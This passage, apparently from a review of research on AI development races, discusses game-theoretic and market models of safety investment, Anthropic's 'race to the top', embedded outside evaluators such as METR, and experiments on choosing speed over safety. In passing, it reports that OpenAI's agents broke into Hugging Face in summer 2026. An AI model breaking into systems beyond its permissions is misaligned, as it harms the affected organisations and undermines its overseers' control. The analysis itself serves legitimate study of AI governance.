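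These two quantities separate three outcomes. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible. If it is above (1 − g)α, mutual racing is unstable, because a leading firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. In between, the firms can either race or move together at the pace of safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. For simplicity, these comparisons treat the hazard as a single rate, although in the paper it can rise as the firms get further ahead of safety.

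An example from the paper sets g at 0.5, α at 2, β at 1 and the hazard at 0.9. The hazard then falls between the limits of 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible. Relative to its current rate of profit, each firm is worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But if a firm slightly in the lead waits while its rival is determined to race, it is worth only 0.340, a little less than if it had raced from the start. So a firm may neglect safety only because it expects its rival to do the same, and evidence that the rival would slow down could change its decision.

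A named threat could matter in the same way. An incident that convinces both firms that the hazard is higher than they thought can make restraint possible where racing had been inevitable. But the danger has to threaten the firms' own future, because in this model they are cautious only to avoid losing profit. A disaster that fell mainly on other people would not stop them from racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about losses to society.

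Faster safety research also favours restraint. If safety advanced at three quarters of top development speed instead of half, the limits in the example would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. With a constant hazard of 0.9, mutual racing would then no longer be stable. But the firms in this model cannot speed up safety research, because it progresses at a fixed rate whatever they spend. The model therefore shows when firms would give safety researchers more time, but not whether they would hire more of them.

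Secrecy makes restraint harder. Developers often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other values stay the same, a firm that breaks an understanding to pace gets 0.345 when its rival notices at once and races too. If the rival took extremely long to notice, the firm could get nearly 0.417, which is more than the 0.40 it gets by keeping to the understanding. At this hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Above the upper limit on the hazard, pacing lasts whatever the delay, and below the lower limit, no amount of openness can sustain it.

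This result can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of a rival usually makes a race more dangerous, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. A team that can choose its safety level only once has a reason to take more risk when it learns that it has a close competitor. A firm that can see what its competitor is doing, and can still respond, can punish a broken promise. Public benchmark scores mostly show how close a competitor is, while inspectors inside a company could report what it is doing.

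Even good monitoring has drawbacks. In *Racing to Ruin*, which assumes that a firm cannot restart after stopping, each firm wants everyone to stop but does not want to be first. If firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, they may race forever. If they notice quickly enough, they always stop eventually, but on average they overshoot the safe point by an amount that depends on the delay. Fast detection also tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before it stops too.

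### How much speed do rivals add?

None of these models shows how large the effect of a rival might be. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to estimate it for three companies during a "takeoff period" that starts when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research again gets a fixed 5 percent of each company's computing power, and the company divides the rest between capability research and customers. A company that moves faster has less time to learn how to make its models safe, and a catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. Finishing earlier also improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, which is 55 percent if it finishes a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals and one third if all three finish together.

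Gan takes his starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. These figures are the group's judgments, and Gan calls his results illustrative. He then models a common rule that sets the same research share for every company to maximise their joint payoff. Under this rule, the companies would slow down, the takeoff period would last 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

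The racing companies go faster for several reasons, which Gan separates by asking how much another month of delay would have to reduce the risk to be acceptable. If the risk is 75 percent, a racing company accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three companies would lower the risk to about 73 percent. Under a common rule, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. In Gan's units, the required benefit is 8.3 percent a month for the racing company and 0.25 percent under the common rule, a 33-fold difference.

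Impatience accounts for 0.25 of the 8.3, because companies value profits less the later they arrive. Another 0.50 comes from harm to others, since each company bears only a third of the danger its speed creates. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes one of these influences. It includes a takeoff period of about 37 months, which follows from his formula.

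| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the harm it causes | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. But if Gan first makes each company count all the harm it causes, removing the prize closes only another 39 percent. The order matters because the prize and the failure to count all the harm reinforce each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger will accept far more risk for the same chance at the prize. The average over both orders is 65 percent, a fairer measure of the contest's effect than 91 percent.

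Even the average depends on how dangerous the race is. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when Gan removes it first and 44 percent on average. On that average, companies' disregard for harm to others accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

Gan also inferred the contest's effect rather than measuring it directly. He assumed that racing companies give half their computing power to capability research, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward an early finish to make that choice worthwhile. He attributed to the contest whatever impatience and harm to others did not explain. If companies hurry for another reason, such as overconfidence or a wish to please investors, his estimate of rivalry includes that too.

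Gan's method no longer works when the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, because the companies would choose to go at least that fast even without a prize for speed. In surveys he cites, AI researchers' typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5 to 10 percent, although they were not asked to imagine a takeoff at full speed. Managers who share that view may hurry even without competition. They might slow down more if they saw convincing evidence of danger than if a competitor disappeared.

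Because the safety share is fixed at 5 percent, the companies in Gan's model respond to rivals by giving up time. Gan also tests a rule that every company must spend 25 percent on safety. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, but the companies use some of the added protection to go faster and raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With that safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had raised its safety share fivefold while a rival was still leading it to take large risks.

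Gan therefore does not expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to slow the race. Six companies signed this voluntary agreement in September 2026 and promised safety controls and outside audits, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. The audits could still lower the risk if they led to more or better safety work.

In Gan's main calculation, each company hurries more as the number of companies grows. With two companies, each gives 11 percent of its computing power to capability research, and the risk is 53 percent. With four, each gives the maximum of 95 percent, and the risk is 81 percent. This calculation assumes that adding companies doesn't change the industry's total danger if the share of computing power given to capability research stays the same. If each new company instead adds as much danger as each existing one, individual companies may slow down as the field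 grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates because more companies are creating it.

Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about a company that slows down alone. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, competitors in their model should slow down too if one firm makes a convincing commitment to safety. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring. But if the prize is worth less than three times what each company keeps without winning, the two rivals speed up when one company slows down slightly.

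### Races without a single winner

In most of these races, the advantage of finishing first creates much of the pressure. When Gan halves the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates, capability research falls from 50 to 8 percent of computing power and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. Arrival dates might matter less if customers can easily switch to a later, better AI model. Askell and colleagues mention evidence that latecomers often do better than pioneers, which is therefore a serious objection to winner-take-all models.

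*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy an AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But some firms may prefer to come second, because they can avoid some of the risk by learning from their rivals' experience. Somebody still has to go first, and firms may wait longer than would be best for them jointly.

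A large prize for the winner can also keep competitors out. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019) models a race in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams enter, because weaker ones would probably lose their money. The race therefore partly determines the number of rivals, whereas Armstrong and colleagues choose the number themselves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually mean less danger, but not if the remaining teams are so evenly matched that none has a comfortable lead.

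According to Gan, the contest would disappear if every company published its capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each company's research would speed up all the others and add to a danger they all shared, so they would slow down as much as under the common rule. This is more a benchmark than a policy proposal, because real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors could use whatever they release.

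The race models of Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan also leave out customers who would pay more for a safer AI system, so precautions can prevent a disaster but never help a company win business. A developer that could attract customers by being more careful than its rival would have a reason to respond to competition with more safety work.

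## When can competition increase safety investment?

Competition can make an AI developer more careful in several ways, each only under certain conditions. Business customers may pay more for a safer system because they bear some of the losses when it fails. A developer can also wait and learn from a rival's mistakes, or copy a rival's safety practices to avoid losing staff.

### Customers who pay for failures

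*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives the example of a travel agency that lets an AI chatbot answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, even though another company built the underlying model. The agency may therefore pay that company for a safer model, or fund its own work to make the model safer.

The paper models one AI provider and several competing clients. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each client over the fee for using its model. Each client can add its own safety training before it competes for customers. Although the provider doesn't pay for accidents, it invests in safety because a safer model saves its clients money, and it can collect part of that saving through the fee.

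Safety investment here means collecting data and training the model on them. A client's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of useful safety data behind its product. With perfect safety training the cost would be a. The value of b shows how much imperfect training adds, and β shows how quickly more data reduce that addition. The client keeps adding data until another unit would cost more than it saves, which happens when

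N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the price of a unit of data, and A measures how strongly the client's profit depends on its cost per sale. If the provider's training already supplies this much, the client adds nothing.

Competition pushes A both up and down. A client with lower costs takes sales from its competitors, so safety is worth more to each client than to all of them together. Suppose that β is 1 and that ten clients sell moderately similar products, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable). Each client then wants twice as much safety data as would maximise the industry's total profit. But more competitors leave each client with fewer sales, so it gains less from reducing its cost per sale and wants less safety data.

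The provider's investment rises with the number of clients, because it can train the model once and charge every client for the improvement. Its data suit each client's business less well than the client's own, so n units from the provider count as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the provider charges a fixed subscription and its clients still do some training themselves, it chooses

n = (mφρλ/λp)^(1/(1−ρ)).

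In this formula, m is the number of clients, φ is the share of each client's gain that the provider can collect, and λp is what the provider pays for a unit of data. The model's safety before any extra training counts as one unit, so n is never below 1.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to a hypothetical market with subscription fees. In this market, β is 1, while ρ, φ and the similarity of the clients' products are each 0.5. The provider and its clients have the same data costs. The table starts with two clients that each want 6.53 units of safety data.

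| Number of clients | Supplied by the provider | Added by each client | Total behind each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 5.53 | 6.53 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 4.15 | 5.40 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 1.85 | 4.35 |
| 20 | 3.81 | 0 | 3.81 |
| 40 | 3.93 | 0 | 3.93 |

As the market grows from two clients to ten, the provider invests more, but each product becomes less safe because the clients cut their own work by more than the provider adds. The provider's effort increases the combined total only after the clients have stopped training the model themselves, and even then the gain is small in this example. A developer's safety budget could therefore grow with its customer base while the products people use become less safe.

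Fiercer competition among a fixed number of clients can also reduce the provider's investment if the provider charges per token (a word or part of a word that the model processes). The fee makes each sale more expensive for the client, so the client loses business to its competitors in addition to paying the fee. With ten clients, the paper's formulas imply that a client loses about $1.23 for each dollar the provider earns above its own costs if the clients' products are moderately similar (0.5 on the scale), and $1.66 if they are almost interchangeable (0.9). The provider can therefore collect less for a safer model. Even with a subscription, it may invest too little because it receives only part of what its clients gain.

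These results concern everyday errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and the paper explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A client cares about harm only if it damages its reputation or leads to a penalty. If a criminal used the same model to attack a hospital, the travel agency might lose nothing and would have no reason to pay for better protection. Higher fines for accidents would increase b, which would raise safety investment but also lower the companies' profits.

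The main analysis also has only one provider, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI invests more in safety because Anthropic exists. Clients who can switch providers would put pressure on a careless developer, but they could also use the threat of switching to negotiate a lower fee, and the fee is the provider's only reason to invest.

### Letting a rival go first

Choi and colleagues model two rival firms that each decide when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can release its system in the first period or hold it back and test it privately, which gives an imperfect indication of whether it is safe. Releasing the system reveals for certain whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe system before the second period. A firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, for example because its users supply data that improve the product. The two systems may share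 flaws because developers build them in similar ways.

Choi and colleagues compare what competing firms do with what would maximise their joint profit. Competition leads to premature release when private tests are good enough that the firms would jointly prefer to wait, but the advantage of going first is large. As a simplified example, suppose that releasing early costs a firm 1 on average, counting both its early profits and its possible liability. If both systems prove safe, each firm later earns 5 if they released at the same time. If one firm released first, it later earns 7 and its rival earns 3. With an 80 percent chance that both systems are safe, going first is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is more than it costs. If the rival releases early, doing the same is also worth 1.6. Both firms therefore release early and bear the cost without gaining an advantage over each other.

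If the chance that both systems are safe were only 40 percent, going first would be worth 0.8, and both firms would wait. Shared methods make premature release more likely because similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, and being first matters most if the rival will also have a safe product.

Competition can instead make firms wait too long when private tests are poor and the systems have similar flaws. A firm then learns more from its rival's release than from its own tests, so each prefers to let the other take the risk. For a given first-mover advantage, the outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. If that probability is low, firms release too early. If it is higher, they hold back even though an early release would increase their joint profit. If it is higher still, no firm releases early, which is also what the firms would choose if they decided together.

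Better testing doesn't always make firms more patient. If the two systems share every flaw, a firm with accurate private tests has little to learn from its rival and loses its main reason to let the rival go first. Choi and colleagues also find that a rival's early release can make a firm more eager to release when the firm's own tests are more informative than the rival's experience. Fear of missing out may then lead both firms to rush, although it is also possible that both wait.

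A firm that waits takes longer to release its system, but it may do less safety research because its rival's customers find the faults for it. The argument also depends on developers being able to withdraw an unsafe system. A developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download its files, and a rival's experience may come too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

Choi and colleagues suggest changing liability as well as reducing first-mover advantages. When a market has only one firm, the firm's interests match society's if it pays the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. A firm that earns $1 for every $3 of value its customers receive keeps a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay a quarter of the damage. With two firms, this rule would align only their joint interest with society's, and each could still gain by releasing before the other.

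### The "race to the top"

Anthropic argues that a careful developer can make its rivals more careful by competing with them. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the company wanted to make safety "something on which AI companies compete", which he called a race to the top. The phrase refers to the spread of good practices, not to building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

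In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei describes how this works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

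Rivalry could plausibly raise safety investment this way, because developers compete for a small number of researchers. But Amodei's account comes from the company that benefits from it, and a rival that becomes "more interested" in a practice hasn't necessarily spent anything on it. Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If so, rivals would overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. That might still lead them to invest more in safety, but in whatever is popular with job candidates, which may not be what reduces risk most.

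An earlier case shows the limits of leading by example. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure how safe the technology was and whether it wanted to start a race. Anthropic gave up a possible head start, and the race began anyway. Outsiders also have little to admire or imitate in an unreleased model.

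### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. They are a better test of the argument because both the promises and the results are public. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for his company that day. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right" but did not outline a policy.

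Six days later, Anthropic announced that it and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended.

Anthropic's minimum would average $200 million a year, or $100 million every six months. That is about 1.7 percent of the $5.93 billion or more that the company spent on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The announcement describes an expected investment in capacity and doesn't show how much of the money will go to checking Anthropic's own models. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, so its $1 billion is partly an investment in a new line of business.

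Accenture is a questionable choice of evaluator by Anthropic's own standards. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic sets for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

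The two companies also had a commercial relationship before the agreement. Their 2025 partnership involved training about 30,000 people on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, and Accenture expected its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in a year. Under that partnership, Anthropic and Accenture agreed to fund a centre inside Accenture to design new products. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's other business.

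METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has fewer such ties, and Anthropic gave it the fullest access. The two companies had made the following arrangements by mid-November.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Assessors | Six METR employees | Apollo Research (six people for four months), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
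| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Alignment and safeguards, with a set task for each assessor |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Models, data, documents and staff selected for each task |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly | Differs by assessor; Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |

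Anthropic has therefore delivered much of what it promised, but only to METR, a small team. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers and that only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said that its other partnerships were at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights, so the evaluator with the $1 billion plan started with less freedom than METR.

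In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot use Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey of misaligned behaviour it had proposed. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

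None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also described the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. Their criticism is somewhat credible because they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, although they had a personal dispute with the company. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and plans further work.

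CNA, drawing on Reuters, reports that both companies had sought significant influence over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Some details of how a company trains a model matter both to its competitors and to anyone judging the model's risks. Rivalry can therefore encourage a developer to promise outside evaluation but also give it a reason to restrict what the evaluators see. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by CNA consider a threat to the evaluators' independence.

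### Did rivalry cause the copying?

OpenAI promised employee-level access within hours of Amodei's essay, so it was probably responding to Anthropic. Companies had used outside testers for years, but they don't usually make the same specific commitment on the same day by coincidence. This supports Amodei's claim that a company can set a standard its competitors feel obliged to match.

The incidents of summer 2026 explain the promise's appeal at least as well. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and the company needed to restore confidence. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter writer who signs as Alberto argues that these hacks, together with the public resignation of the Anthropic researcher Coxon, prepared people to accept Amodei's proposal. He also mentions the possibility that Amodei's essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's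 share sale.

These influences are hard to separate because OpenAI was both Anthropic's closest rival and the company with the most prominent incident, and either would have given it a reason to copy the pledge. The case for rivalry would be stronger if a close competitor with no recent incident had made the same commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk both supported Amodei's proposal, but Alberto reports a matching commitment only from Altman.

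Infobae reports that Anthropic had been building its system of outside evaluators since 2025, and METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports in the year before the October agreement. The summer's incidents therefore cannot explain why Anthropic began working with outside evaluators, though they may explain why it offered them so much more access in September.

Political pressure also affected what OpenAI did. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the company linked its agreements to the independent assessments it had promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The agreements may satisfy the accord but don't provide employee-level access. Anthropic's example seems to have been enough to get a quick promise from OpenAI, but the part it delivered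 is closer to what the government had asked for.

### Does influence require racing?

Anthropic can attract researchers and put pressure on OpenAI partly because it builds some of the most capable models. Critics object that it therefore has to take part in the race it wants to make safer. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are inadequate. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing a share sale when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

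Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough and has asked for legislation. He defends staying in the race by arguing that abstaining would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. In the passage quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He also points to trade-offs the company has accepted, including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model to improve security and alignment.

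The delay is better evidence than the promise to stop because, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would know when to stop. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second or joint first place, and says Amodei accepts this. If so, the need for influence justifies staying close to the leader but not trying to extend a lead. METR's role suggests that an organisation can have some influence without building advanced models, although METR depends on developers to give it access.

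A company that races in order to influence its rivals lowers the overall risk only if its example removes more danger than its racing adds. In Gan's race model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent when one of three companies slows down alone. On those figures, a company that stayed in the race would have to reduce the risk by more than 18 percentage points through the practices its rivals copied. The required reduction would be smaller if AI were less dangerous than Gan assumes, or if a new competitor took the place of the company that slowed down.

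## In experiments, what makes people choose speed over safety?

Race models predict how a calculating developer would respond to a rival. People may behave differently, so a few researchers have put them into simplified races and recorded their choices. In the experiment closest to an AI race, participants mostly reacted to what their opponent had just done. Raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference, and falling behind made people less careful only in some situations.

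### The model behind the experiment

The experiment draws on a race described in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers compete over a series of rounds. In each round they split a market in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish the race wins a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions saves their cost and moves s times as fast as one that takes them, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings.

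The developers in this model imitate each other instead of calculating. Occasionally one compares its earnings with another's and tends to copy whoever earned more. Unsafe play can therefore spread because unsafe developers earn more than careful ones in a mixed population, even if every developer would earn more if all were careful.

Suppose the prize is 100, careful developers need ten rounds to finish, s is 1.5, and the market's earnings are small enough to ignore. Two careful developers split the prize and earn 5 per round each. Two careless ones finish in 6.7 rounds, so each would earn 7.5 per round without setbacks, or 3 on average if the risk of a setback is 60 percent. A careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize.

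| Risk of setback | Careful against careful | Careless against careless | Careless against careful | Which behaviour spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6.75 | 13.5 | Careless |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 6 | Careless |
| 90% | 5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Careful |

At a risk of 60 percent, developers earn more if all of them are careful than if all are careless. But when half are careless, the careless half earn an average of 4.5 per round and the careful half earn 2.5, so carelessness spreads. Carelessness spreads despite leaving everyone worse off whenever the risk p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or between 33 and 78 percent in this example. Above 78 percent, caution spreads without regulation. Below 33 percent, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones, and Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would do harm. That conclusion depends on counting only the developers' earnings,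 since the model leaves out any harm a disaster does to the public.

Carelessness spreads at higher levels of risk when there are more than two developers, because at least one competitor is more likely to be careless and win. A very long race has the opposite effect, because each round's earnings, and the chance of losing them by being caught cutting corners, matter more than the distant prize. At a risk of 60 percent, carelessness takes over in a short race and caution takes over in a long one.

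### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned this model into an online game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant acted as a company racing one anonymous competitor for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players simultaneously choose Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5. Each earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These payoffs come from Han and colleagues' model when nobody is caught. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied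 players get 50 each.

Each Unsafe choice also adds to a player's risk of a setback. The risk equals the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. If the maximum is 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 percent risk. Only players who win or tie can suffer the setback, and those who do lose everything they earned in the race.

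Both players do better if they both choose Safe, unless the maximum risk is low. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent.

### Why a player who is behind is tempted

Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and two players have finished four rounds. One chose Safe every time and is at 4 steps, with 3.6 points. The other chose Unsafe once and is at 4.5 steps, with 5.4 points. The table shows how many points each can expect in total if the fifth round is the last.

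| Player and choice | If the other chooses Safe | If the other chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Behind, Safe | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Behind, Unsafe | 49.3 | 5.6 |
| Ahead, Safe | 93.6 | 49.3 |
| Ahead, Unsafe | 81.9 | 81.6 |

If the leader chooses Safe, the follower can tie by choosing Unsafe. The follower then has 6 points plus half the prize, or 56 points, with a 12 percent risk of a setback (one fifth of 60 percent), so the expected total is 56 × 0.88 = 49.3. A follower who chooses Safe instead loses and keeps 4.6 points. If the leader chooses Unsafe, the follower loses either way but still earns more by choosing Unsafe, and the loser cannot suffer a setback.

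The leader prefers to play Safe if the follower does too. But a leader who expects the follower to try to catch up does better with Unsafe, so the follower's temptation to catch up makes both players less careful. Changing the maximum risk hardly alters the follower's choice, because drawing level is worth 54.9 points when the maximum is 10 percent and still 45.9 points when it is 90 percent. The race continues four times out of five, and when it does, the follower has less reason to hurry because there may be another chance to catch up.

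### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups. The original model predicts a clear difference because the two groups fall on either side of its 78 percent limit, and an analysis of the experiment's rules also predicts more caution at 90 percent.

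The group with a maximum of 10 percent chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This suggests that people do respond to a large enough change in risk, but the evidence is weak. The researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum of 60 percent and 43 percent in the group with a maximum of 90 percent. The difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other.

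The second prediction was about personal attitudes to risk. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was copying. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 2.4 times as high. At those odds, someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 70 percent of the time. The size of the effect depends on the analysis, though. Among participants who had just played Safe themselves, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by 1.9 in the main analysis but by only 1.3 in the one the researchers had planned in advance, where the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. The planned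 analysis accounts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play. This may hide some copying, because a pair can develop that tendency by copying each other.

The evidence on falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The next table, calculated from the fullest analysis, shows how each step of lead changed the odds of choosing Unsafe.

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
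|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | Odds fall by 26% |
| Participant chose Safe, opponent Unsafe | Odds fall by 7% |
| Participant chose Unsafe, opponent Safe | Odds rise by 19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | Odds rise by 23% |

After a round in which both players chose Safe, people who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, as the title implies. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. After choosing Unsafe themselves, people who were ahead were more likely than those behind to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, people who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

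Being behind may push players toward Unsafe more than the results suggest. Under the game's rules, a player can only fall behind by choosing Safe more often than the opponent, so habitually cautious people tend to end up behind. They might choose Unsafe more often to catch up, yet still choose it less often than the players ahead of them. Researchers could separate the effect of being behind from that of habitual caution by randomly putting players ahead or behind before the first round.

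### Patent races

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, varied players' starting positions in an experiment where pairs competed to reach a level of knowledge that won a prize. Players chose how much to spend on research each round and made no safety decisions. On average, players who were level with their opponent made the most effort, followed by leaders, then followers.

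An earlier patent-race experiment found a weaker effect of position. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the theory that the gap between competitors determines how much each invests. The gap mostly did not have the predicted effect, and leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind.

Neither experiment supports a general rule that people speed up when they fall behind. The patent race results probably differ from the AI race results because speed costs money in a patent race, so a player with little chance of winning saves money by giving up. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, the faster option also pays more right away, and a player who is already losing has nothing more to lose from a setback. For an AI company that falls behind, skipping tests saves time and money, but training a better model is expensive. The company may cut safety work to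 catch up, or it may stop competing for the most advanced models and so need less of the safety work that goes with them.

### Intelligence Rising

A tabletop game called Intelligence Rising comes closer to a company's actual decisions. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research capacity among projects, including safety research, so a company team has something like a budget.

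*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, but often gave it low priority themselves. They typically put most of their capacity into making AI more powerful, then rushed to complete the missing safety research near the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

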